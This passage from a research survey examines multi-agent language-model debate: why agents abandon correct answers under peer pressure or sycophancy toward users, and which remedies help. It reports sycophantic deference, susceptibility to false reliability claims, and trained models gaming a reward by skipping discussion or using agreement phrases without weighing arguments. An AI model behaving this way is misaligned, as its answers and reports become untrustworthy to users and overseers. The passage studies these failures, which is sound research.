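Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma kept its answer more often when it could see that answer. Claude Sonnet showed the opposite effect. It changed 11% of its decisions when the prompt left out its earlier answer and 55% when the answer appeared as part of a conversation with a user who then argued against it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. How well a judge resists an argument therefore depends on whether the argument seems to come from the user or from one of two competing parties.

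These cases have no agreed right answer, so the results can't show whether the better advocate led a judge towards or away from the truth. They do suggest that judges respond to more than delivery. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That side won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, although only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

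## What makes an agent abandon a correct answer?

An agent may give up a correct answer during a debate for several reasons. The debate prompt asks it to answer again, which can change an answer even without peers. The prompt also shows what the peers answered, how many of them disagree and what reasons they gave. Training may also have made the model generally inclined to agree with what it reads. An ordinary debate combines all of these influences, so the transcript alone can't show which one changed the answer.

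### Asking again, showing answers, showing reasons

Hao and colleagues varied how much information the agents received. Their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. For 1,040 of these, each copy answered again in three separate sessions, starting each time from its own initial answer. In one session, the copy saw only that answer and was asked to reconsider. In another, it also saw the four peers' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning too. With five copies per question, this gives 5,200 cases.

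Hao and colleagues classify a change as reconsideration if the copy also changed its answer when alone. They call it strict conformity if the copy kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's after seeing only the peers' answers. The remaining category covers copies that kept their answer in both of those sessions and adopted a peer's only when they could also read the reasoning.

| | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
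|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration without peers | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adoption only after reasoning | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 (2.8%) | – | – | – |
| No change in any session | 1,687 (32.4%) | – | – | – |

The copies began with a right answer in 1,918 cases and abandoned it in 913 of them across the first three categories. Almost half of those losses (452) happened without any peers. Peers' answers account for another 295 and their reasoning for 166. Peers' reasoning is the only one of the three categories in which copies lost more right answers than they gained.

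These shares cover only the questions on which the copies disagreed, about a fifth of the total. The copies never reconsidered the 3,852 questions on which they had all agreed, and they would probably have changed fewer answers there.

The order of the categories also favours reconsideration as an explanation, because a copy that changed its answer both alone and after seeing its peers' answers is counted as reconsidering. In the session that showed only answers, 1,342 of the 2,436 changes came from copies that had also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer.

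Some of the changes agents make when they reconsider are random. On GPQA, pairs of identical, independent runs gave different answers 22.4% of the time. Copies changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider", so the wording of the request mattered too. Randomness can also inflate strict conformity, because a copy that kept its answer in its one session alone might have changed it in another, and its new answer could match a peer's by chance.

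Models differ widely in how often they change their answers. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made it more likely to keep its own.

For GPT-4o, debate with peers made the majority answer no more accurate overall than reconsideration alone. The majority was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at the start and on 77.35% after either process. Compared with reconsideration alone, debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

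### What a peer's reasons add

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer fixed and varied what accompanied it. They chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to abandon correct answers. The prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer and showed one peer that disagreed. The table gives the share of agents that chose the peer's wrong answer.

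| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A specific wrong argument misled all three models more than generic text did, but the specific arguments were about 100 tokens longer, so length may explain part of the difference. Compared with a bare claim of correctness, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely.

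The bare claim is close to a test of assertiveness, since it presents the answer insistently but without reasons. Compared with the answer alone, it added almost nothing for GPT-4o, 3.8 points for DeepSeek and 14.4 points for Qwen3-Plus.

GPT-4o's high rates don't apply to ordinary debates. In 193 of the 500 cases, the prompt presented the correct answer as GPT-4o's earlier one, but GPT-4o had initially chosen the wrong answer that the peer was defending. In some cases where it seemed to abandon a correct answer, it was therefore returning to its original one.

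*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) split real peer messages into answers and reasoning, and measured how each changed the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own. Each debate was among three copies of the same model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, and the 2,400 questions covered knowledge, values and safety. For Qwen, the final answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, the reasoning without its final-answer line by 3.7, and the whole message by 7.0.

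Reasoning therefore had more influence than the answer. This is consistent with the smaller count for reasoning in Hao and colleagues' table, which includes only agents that hadn't changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers. Removing the final-answer line doesn't necessarily hide the answer, because the reasoning may still point to one option.

### Does the agent decide before it reasons?

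Batra and colleagues compared debate with a control they call reflection. Reflection, like Li and colleagues' private revision, uses as many model calls as debate but leaves out the peers' responses, so its prompts are shorter.

The researchers then looked at responses in which an agent changed its answer. They forced the agent to choose an option after it had read the prompt but before it had written any reasoning. The table shows how often this forced choice matched the new answer the agent went on to give.

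| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In many debate turns, the agent favoured the new answer before it wrote an argument for it. Its written reasoning may have justified a choice it had already made because of what its peers wrote. Such a transcript could look like careful reconsideration even if the agent had mostly copied an answer.

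Part of the gap is expected, since a debate prompt usually contains the answer the agent will switch to, while a reflection prompt usually doesn't. The forced choice also failed to predict a third to a half of the changes in debate, so the agent's own reasoning may still decide many of them. The test covers all changes of answer, including corrections, so it doesn't give a separate figure for abandoned correct answers.

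### Where peer influence enters the network

Batra and colleagues also traced how a peer's message affects the final answer inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, many of which use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the text draw information from earlier positions. The researchers blocked attention to the messages of disagreeing peers and measured how much this reduced the messages' influence.

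Blocking attention to the peers' messages only from the position where the model chooses its answer removed about 20% to 30% of their influence. Blocking it from every position after the messages removed all of their influence in Llama and Gemma and 80% in Qwen. Most of the influence therefore enters while the model processes the text between the messages and its choice (including its own earlier response), and later positions pass it on.

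The remaining fifth in Qwen probably bypasses the block through the 24 of its 32 layers that don't use ordinary attention. These layers carry information forward in a running summary, which the block doesn't affect. A study of attention alone would underestimate peer influence in such a model.

The researchers tested how deep in the network this happens by replacing the internal values for a description of the peer with those from a different description. The replacement had an effect in early layers but almost none from about halfway through the network, so information from the description had already passed to later parts of the text by then. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, similarly trace switches from right to wrong answers to attention in the middle layers (14 to 18).

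These experiments show where the information travels, but they don't show whether the model uses it well, because a sound correction and a persuasive mistake may follow the same route.

### Being outnumbered

Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon right answers that no peer shared, but those may also have been the answers agents were most likely to change on their own. Hao and colleagues' data reduce this problem because the analysis can include only agents that kept a right answer when they reconsidered alone. The table shows how often these agents then switched to a peer's wrong answer.

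| Peers who shared the right answer | Agents | Switched after seeing answers | Switched after seeing answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 of 4 | 238 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 2 of 4 | 362 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 768 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Peers' reasoning made a large difference to agents with zero or one ally, but almost none to agents with two or three. Question difficulty could still explain part of this pattern.

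An experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that the number of peers giving an answer affects whether an agent switches to it, although the agents in this experiment began with a wrong answer. They kept the question and the agent's starting answer fixed and changed only how many of its four peers gave the correct answer. With no correct peers, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. The share rose to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The agents saw no arguments, so the peers' answers alone produced the change.

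A wrong majority sways an agent much less when the question is easy for it. In another test, the agent started with the right answer, then saw three anonymous peers give the same wrong answer and one give the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in only 5.05% of 14,055 cases, and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. In the table above, agents with one ally did so 41.6% of the time. The gap is probably due mainly to the questions. The table covers only questions on which the copies had disagreed, while more than four-fifths of the cases in this test came from questions that all five copies of GPT-4o had answered correctly.

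Batra and colleagues looked at groups of three copies of the same model that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of these groups settled on the initial majority's answer.

Agreement also made the group's members more likely to be wrong together. After three rounds, all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often in debate than in reflection, by between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters,

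3 / (1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' correctness. If their errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the group has three effective voters. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and the group has one. On questions that began with disagreement, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. An agent that later recovers the right answer is then likely to face a united opposition.

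### Right and wrong majorities in logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tracks agents in right and wrong majorities as they discuss puzzles. Each player in a puzzle makes a statement and is either a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who can do either. For every role the agents discussed, the researchers recorded whether each agent started in the majority and whether it ended with the right answer.

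Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, regardless of model. Models differed much more when the majority was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped a wrong majority in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one team.

The researchers suggest that weaker agents defer to the majority instead of engaging with the evidence. Flash-Lite may also have been unable to solve the puzzle. A stronger model can find the right role alone on a second attempt, and the study has no control in which agents reconsider without peers. Flash-Lite's escape rate also differed between teams, so part of the gap may come from its teammates.

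Agents rarely broke away from a wrong majority, but of all the changes the researchers tracked, this one had the strongest positive link with a puzzle's final accuracy.

### Can better reasoning help weaker teammates less?

The same study reports what it calls a "strong model paradox". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of each agent's arguments from 1 to 4. In puzzles with eight players, after an argument rated 3 or 4, teammates reached the right answer 80% of the time when the argument came from GPT-5-mini and 93% of the time when it came from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

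The proposed explanation is that weaker models abandon correct answers because they can't judge the quality of the arguments they read. This fits the finding that agents ended up right more than 90% of the time when they followed well-rated arguments, while most models were right less than 55% of the time when they went against the ratings.

But the two speakers had different listeners. According to the published list of teams, GPT-5-mini argued with Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1-mini argued with Qwen-Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably reach the right answer more often than Flash-Lite whoever was speaking, which could produce the paradox even if GPT-5-mini's arguments were more helpful. A fair test would give both speakers' arguments to the same listeners on the same puzzles.

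### A tendency to agree

Some researchers use "sycophancy" to describe agents that yield to one another, as well as models that agree with users. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it as an agent putting harmony ahead of its assigned task. They wrote eight versions of the agents' instructions, describing roles that range from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that makes its answers less accurate.

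In debates without a judge, groups of only highly agreeable agents did worst, and mixtures of peacemakers and troublemakers did best. The experiment shows that instructions to agree can damage a debate, but not that a similar tendency causes the losses when agents receive no such instructions.

Yao and colleagues also measure a "disagreement collapse rate", which is the share of cases in which the agents don't all end up right, among those where they initially disagree and at least one is right. This measure is broader than verdict collapse because it includes groups that had no correct majority to lose, such as one that starts with one right agent and two wrong ones and never changes.

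Debate can improve accuracy even when the disagreement collapse rate is high. Three copies of Qwen3-32B had a rate of 31.7% on MMLU-Pro, yet their accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for a single copy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 86.4% on CommonsenseQA, and accuracy fell slightly, from 85.0% to 83.7%.

To detect a tendency to agree, researchers need to separate what an agent says in the group from the answer it gives alone. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by measuring how often an agent endorses a claim it privately disagrees with. But the claim comes from a user, so the measure captures deference to the user rather than to a peer.

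Du and colleagues suggested that models may defer in this way because training on human feedback rewards agreeable answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo found evidence against this as the main cause. They varied how a message reached the model and how strong the consensus behind it appeared, and models switched from right to wrong answers 44% to 98% of the time. Base models, which haven't had this training, showed the same pattern in all four model families tested, so a model can follow a wrong consensus without having learned to please people. The training appeared to reduce the problem somewhat.

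### Who appears to be speaking

In peer debate, the prompt labels one earlier response as the agent's own. Batra and colleagues swapped this label between the agent's response and a disagreeing peer's without changing either text. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds in favour of its answer by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another position in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most.

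Agents favour a text partly because the prompt attributes it to them. This preference makes them more likely to keep their earlier answers, whether right or wrong. It helps explain why Laustsen and colleagues found that a model could become easier to persuade when its earlier answer was missing.

The way a peer is described also affects whether an agent adopts its answer. Batra and colleagues attributed the same message to a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each difference multiplied the odds of choosing the peer's answer.

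| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three models gave more weight to track record than to status. The agents had no way to check the record, so a false claim of reliability could help a wrong answer win.

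An agent can influence its peers without a name or a reputation. Hao and colleagues identified peers only by number, and copies of GPT-4o still adopted their answers. Anonymity can remove the effect of status, but agents can still be swayed by how many peers give an answer and by the arguments for it.

### Debates that hardly change any answers

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that answers were much more stable on opinion questions. Groups of two or three models debated 50 political and social questions with fixed answer options. Each group consisted of copies of one model, different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixture of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, Qian prompted the speaker to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

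Tone strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed. They reported strong agreement with a peer in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Their answers changed far less than their stated agreement. A model chose the same option in its initial answer and its last debate turn in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In debates between two models, they switched options in only about 4% to 5% of turns.

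After a peer objected, Qwen often agreed less strongly with its own earlier statement but kept its answer. Its most likely rating of the statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the probability of its chosen option barely changed. This effect would not show up in a count of changed answers, and it is much smaller than a count of agreeable replies would suggest.

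Qian's results limit the sycophancy explanation, since models can sound agreeable and still keep their answers. The results don't show that the same models would keep correct answers in mathematics or science, where a peer can point out a definite error or make a convincing mistake. Models don't always keep their answers on opinion questions either, since the smaller Llama often changed its verdict in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's moral debates.

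### When a confident wrong answer tends to win

The evidence for the conditions below varies in strength. "Experiment" means researchers changed the condition, "correlational" means they only observed it alongside the outcome, and "conjectured" means it is a proposed explanation without a direct test. Some experiments measured all changes of answer, not only changes away from a correct one.

| Condition | Status | Basis |
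|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer comes with a plausible argument about the question | Experiment | Raised adoption in all three models that Hao and colleagues tested, though the arguments were longer than the generic text |
| The prompt describes the wrong side as reliable | Experiment | A strong stated record increased influence in all three of Batra and colleagues' models |
| The agent already considered the wrong answer fairly likely | Experiment | Cho and colleagues' listeners switched more often to their second choice than to their last |
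| The prompt hides the agent's earlier answer or attributes it to a peer | Experiment | Reduced resistance in several models, but Claude Sonnet resisted more when Suttle and Lillis hid its answer |
| The prompt tells all the agents to seek harmony | Experiment | Groups of peacemakers did worst in Yao and colleagues' debates |
| The wrong side insists that it is correct | Experiment, mixed results | A large effect on Qwen3-Plus, a small one on DeepSeek and almost none on GPT-4o |
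| The right side sounds hesitant | Experiment for judges, conjectured for peers | Hesitant wording made model judges less likely to choose correct responses |
| The agent has few or no allies | Correlational for right answers | The matching experiment used agents that began with wrong answers |
| The question is hard for the agent | Correlational | Agents rarely gave way on questions that their copies had all answered correctly |
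| The wrong side states a higher confidence score | Correlational | Vamosi and Forkert found more changes after confident critiques, but their arguments may also have been better |
| The agent is too weak to judge the arguments | Conjectured | Flash-Lite rarely escaped wrong majorities, but may have been unable to solve the puzzles |
| Training on human feedback has made the agent too agreeable | Conjectured | Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern in models without that training |

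## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A remedy for verdict collapse can also block corrections, so it raises accuracy only if it prevents more collapses than corrections. Some users might accept a remedy that doesn't meet this condition. For example, an organisation that already relies on majority votes may mind new errors more than existing ones that debate could have fixed. It would then need to state how many lost corrections it will accept for each collapse prevented.

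Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, but two such changes have achieved little. Promising agents a reward for correct answers did not stop them from abandoning correct ones, and copies of GPT-4o still swayed one another when they were identified only by numbers. Researchers have also tried cancelling debates, giving confident agents more weight and retraining the models.

### Cancelling debates

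Li and colleagues tested the most direct remedy on debates they had already recorded. A rule picks which debates to cancel, and in those the initial majority answer becomes the verdict. In the rest, the recorded verdict stands. The value of a rule is

*w*₁ × (collapses prevented) − *w*₂ × (corrections lost),

where the weights express how much each kind of error matters. With both weights at 1, dividing the result by the number of debates gives the change in accuracy.

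| Rule | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel every debate | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | −553 | 3.20 |
| Cancel if the majority changes in round 1 | 1,255 | 74 | 56 | +18 | 0.76 |
| Cancel by a learned rule using round 1 | 1,255 | 59 | 42 | +17 | 0.71 |

Cancelling every debate would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. The policy is worthwhile only to someone who considers a collapse more than 3.2 times (804/251) as bad as a missed correction.

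The first row pools four small models with widely varying ratios, including 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 for Phi-4-mini and 9.2 for Qwen3-4B. Cancelling every debate means voting on the initial answers, which takes three responses per question instead of twelve. Debate among copies of Llama therefore used four times as many responses for a gain of 0.6 points.

Li and colleagues also tried cancelling only the debates of agents that had readily changed their answers when challenged beforehand. They tuned this rule on all but one of the models, then tested it on the remaining model. No version that cancelled any debates improved accuracy during tuning, so the final rule cancelled none.

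The two rules that use round 1 did come out ahead on a separate set of debates, but collapses were unusually common there. All of them came from four models, apparently the Qwen models whose responses had ended before they reached an answer. The majority-change rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 49 corrections in these models' debates, but in all the others it prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

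Corrections also tend to come early, so a rule like this helps only when collapses outnumber corrections among the early changes. In the larger set of debates, information from round 1 raised the AUROC for predicting collapse from 0.669 to 0.768. Better prediction doesn't remove the problem, though, because the disagreement that predicts a collapse can also come before a correction.

### Weighting votes by confidence

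Another approach lets the debate finish but changes how the votes count. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss questions for up to three rounds. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then saw all three responses, along with examples of human explanations that had corrected the other models' mistakes. The score of each answer was

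Σ *f*(*p*ᵢ), summed over the agents that chose it,

where *p*ᵢ is agent *i*'s stated confidence and *f* is a function that corrects for overconfidence. The answer with the highest score became the verdict.

In a hypothetical team of three, two agents are right and one is wrong.

| | Answer | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy at that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Right | 40% | 70% |
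| Agent 2 | Right | 50% | 75% |
| Agent 3 | Wrong | 95% | 60% |

A plain vote picks the right answer. Weighting the votes by stated confidence makes the wrong answer win, 0.95 to 0.90, while weighting them by each agent's actual accuracy makes the right answer win, 1.45 to 0.60.

This correction needs a separate record for each agent. The *ReConcile* formula applies the same function to every agent's confidence, so any function that rises with confidence would still give agent 3 the largest weight. Such a function could restore the right verdict only by narrowing the gaps between the weights.

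Agents usually state such high confidence that one cannot outweigh two in this way. GPT-4o's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97, and one agent at 100 cannot outweigh two at 97. Adding such scores gives nearly the same result as a plain vote, which may be why weighting improved Chen and colleagues' results only slightly.

Adding confidences can also fail when they are accurate. In the earlier example, with one model that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, the weaker pair's combined weight of 1.2 still outvotes the strong model's 0.9. A better weight here is the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is 2.20 for the strong model and 0.41 for each weak one. The strong model then always outvotes the other two, so they no longer reduce accuracy, but they don't improve it either.

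Weighting votes by log-odds makes overconfidence more dangerous. An agent that claims 99% confidence gets a weight of 4.6, more than three agents at 80% combined. A team that uses log-odds therefore needs well-calibrated confidence much more than a team that adds up percentages.

Chen and colleagues' system beat all the methods that used only one of its three models, including one that sampled a single model repeatedly with the same average number of calls. Each test used 100 questions, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to combining different models. The main baselines don't include a vote among the three models without discussion, so we can't tell from them how much discussion adds to combining the models.

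### Sharing confidence during the debate

Lin and Hooi's ConfMAD system (*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*) lets agents see one another's confidence before they revise their answers. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Both models answered independently and then took two turns each. If they still disagreed, the more confident model's answer became the verdict.

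In one version, Lin and Hooi asked the models for a confidence score. In another, they used the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. They calibrated each kind of score with Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a raw score into an estimated chance of being right. The table gives results for calibrated token probabilities. BigGSM contains long calculations, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

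| Partner and task | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BigGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BBH | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4, BigGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4, BBH | 71.8% | 73.8% | 77.7% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.5% |
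| Phi-4, MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.5% |

Debate with shared confidence beat the better model alone in seven of the eight rows, and debate without it did so in five. Sharing confidence most clearly reversed a loss on MMLU with Llama, where the pair scored almost four points below Llama alone in ordinary debate but above it when the models shared confidence.

The last two columns differ in how remaining disagreements were settled, as well as in what the debaters read. Without confidence scores, they were settled by a random choice. Still, the discussion seems to account for most of the gain, because the debaters' own final answers improved almost as much as the verdict. Averaged over the eight rows, the verdict's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.0%, and the accuracy of the debaters' final answers rose from 72.4% to 75.6%.

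The benefit also depends on the calibration method. With stated confidence, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 scored 73.0% on BigGSM after Platt scaling. They scored only 67.5% when the researchers instead sorted the confidence scores into bins and assigned each bin its observed accuracy. That is below the 69.3% the pair reached without confidence scores.

These pairs can't show whether confidence sharing changes the influence of model size, because GPT-4o-mini's size is unknown. A disagreement between two agents also has no initial majority, so the results don't include a count of verdict collapses.

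### Diverse answers and trained confidence

In the counting theory, ordinary debate among copies of a model leaves expected accuracy unchanged. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests two remedies with five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. One changes the debate's starting answers, and the other trains the models to state their confidence accurately and use it.

For the diverse start, a program samples ten answers and keeps five that include as many different answers as possible. At least one of the five was right on 91.0% of questions for Qwen, up from 79.2% with ordinary sampling, and on 90.3% for Llama, up from 74.2%. But the selection can remove a correct majority. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are all different, the debate starts with five different answers, only one of them right.

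The confidence training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to

*z* ln *w* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *w*).

Under this scoring rule, a model gets its highest average score by stating its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time scores an average of −0.61 if it states 70%, −0.76 if it states 90% and −1.39 if it states 99%. Another stage of training gives the model its peers' answers and confidence scores, then rewards it for both a correct revised answer and an accurate confidence score.

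In that stage, the models learned to skip the discussion and output only an answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This restored some engagement, but a model can earn the reward by using the phrases without weighing its peers' arguments.

On difficult questions, training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Measuring how consistently a model gave the same answer produced a higher AUROC, about 0.85 for both, but requires repeated sampling.

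The next table averages accuracy over six benchmarks, two of which the researchers did not use in training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote among five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from a diverse start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse start, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Training with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
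| Diverse start, training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The combined method beat a plain vote on all six benchmarks for both models, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The diverse start alone made a correct answer available in many more debates but added at most about one point, evidently because picking out the correct answer was harder than generating one.

The researchers compared ordinary and confidence-trained debates that started from the same initial answers. With Qwen, the trained version corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones. But every team consisted of copies of one model, so it remains untested whether a large model and a small one could learn to interpret each other's confidence.

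### Answers from before and after the debate

A right answer that an agent abandons is still in the record, so a system can choose it even if the debate ends in a wrong answer. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) applies this idea to two agents that exchange reasoning once. Each agent answers before and after the exchange, with a calibrated confidence for each answer.

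Their main method, gated fusion, first chooses between each agent's earlier and later answers, taking the later one only if the agent's confidence, measured in log-odds, rose by more than a learned threshold. If the two agents' chosen answers match, it adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the more confident answer and subtracts the other answer's log-odds from that answer's.

Suppose the surviving confidences are 80% and 70%. If the agents agree, the combined confidence is

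(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%.

If the agents disagree, the combined probability is 63% for the first agent's answer. This calculation treats the agents as independent, although they have read each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to known questions. The median discount was 0.65, which lowers the 90% in the example to 81% and the 63% to 59%. The discount makes the confidence more accurate but doesn't change which answer wins.

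Another method takes a vote among all four answers, using learned weights. Elahi and colleagues tested both methods on 30 pairs drawn from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some pairs were evenly matched, and others combined an accurate model with a weaker one. The table shows the average change in F1 points compared with the pair's better model working alone. For the three methods that use confidence, it shows the results with stated confidence.

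| Method | Yes-or-no reading questions | Stance, VAST | Stance, EZStance | Hate speech | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only after disagreement | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| ConfMAD | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
| Weighted vote of four answers | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| Gated fusion | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

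ConfMAD helped on MMLU, as it had in Lin and Hooi's tests, but did about as badly as ordinary debate on the other tasks. Sharing confidence may therefore work best on questions with clear right answers. Keeping the initial answers available avoided most of the losses but made the gain on MMLU slightly smaller.

Skipping the debate when the models already agree also avoided most of the damage, and it was the best method for detecting hate speech. It needs no threshold or learned weights, and it saves the compute that the skipped debates would have used.

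Gated fusion's clearer advantage is that its confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones more reliably than the confidence of single agents or either basic form of debate. A user could send the least confident verdicts to a person for checking. But debate can raise an agent's confidence without any new evidence. The gate's learned threshold can adjust for the usual rise, but it can't separate justified rises from unjustified ones.

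Elahi and colleagues averaged the results over all kinds of pairs, so the table doesn't show whether gated fusion protects a strong model from a much weaker partner.

### Training agents to be more stable

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, treat instability as a sign that a debate is failing. They measure how often agents change their answers, how much they disagree during the debate and how unsettled the final vote is, including whether removing one agent would change the verdict. On GSM8K, the final-vote measure averaged 0.67 for wrong verdicts and 0.09 for right ones.

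The researchers then trained the agents with the reward

*α* × stability + *β* × agreement + *γ* × certainty + *λ* × correctness.

Less stable agents get larger weights on stability, agreement and certainty, and a smaller weight on correctness. A team that agrees on a wrong answer from the start earns full marks on the first three. If three of five agents start wrong and all switch to the right answer in the first exchange, the team scores 0.85 for stability, 0.90 for agreement and 1 for certainty. With equal weights, the gain in correctness outweighs that loss. But if a team can't find the right answer, the reward is still higher for agreeing on a wrong one than for continuing to disagree, which could remove the warning sign the researchers identified.

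Five different models took part, including Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. They answered independently and then debated for five rounds.

| Task | Untrained debate | Trained debate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 92.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 91.5% |

These are the largest gains of any remedy here, but they started from a low baseline. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a single copy of the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.8% on GSM8K, which is 22 points above Tang and colleagues' untrained team of five and almost as high as their trained team's score. The prompts and test conditions may differ, but a single trained model could plausibly have matched the team.

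The experiments also leave the cause of the gains unclear. Removing any one of the three stability terms lowered accuracy on GSM8K to between 84.8% and 88.2%, still far above untrained debate. Tang and colleagues did not test a reward for correctness alone. The other two training methods they tried, both adapted from general multi-agent learning, reached 73.6% and 75.8%.

Another set of their results is hard to reconcile with the main ones. The five-agent team gained an average of 19 points across the three tasks, but when the researchers sorted questions by uncertainty, the average gain in every band was below that, ranging from 2.1 points in the lowest band to 18.3 in the highest.

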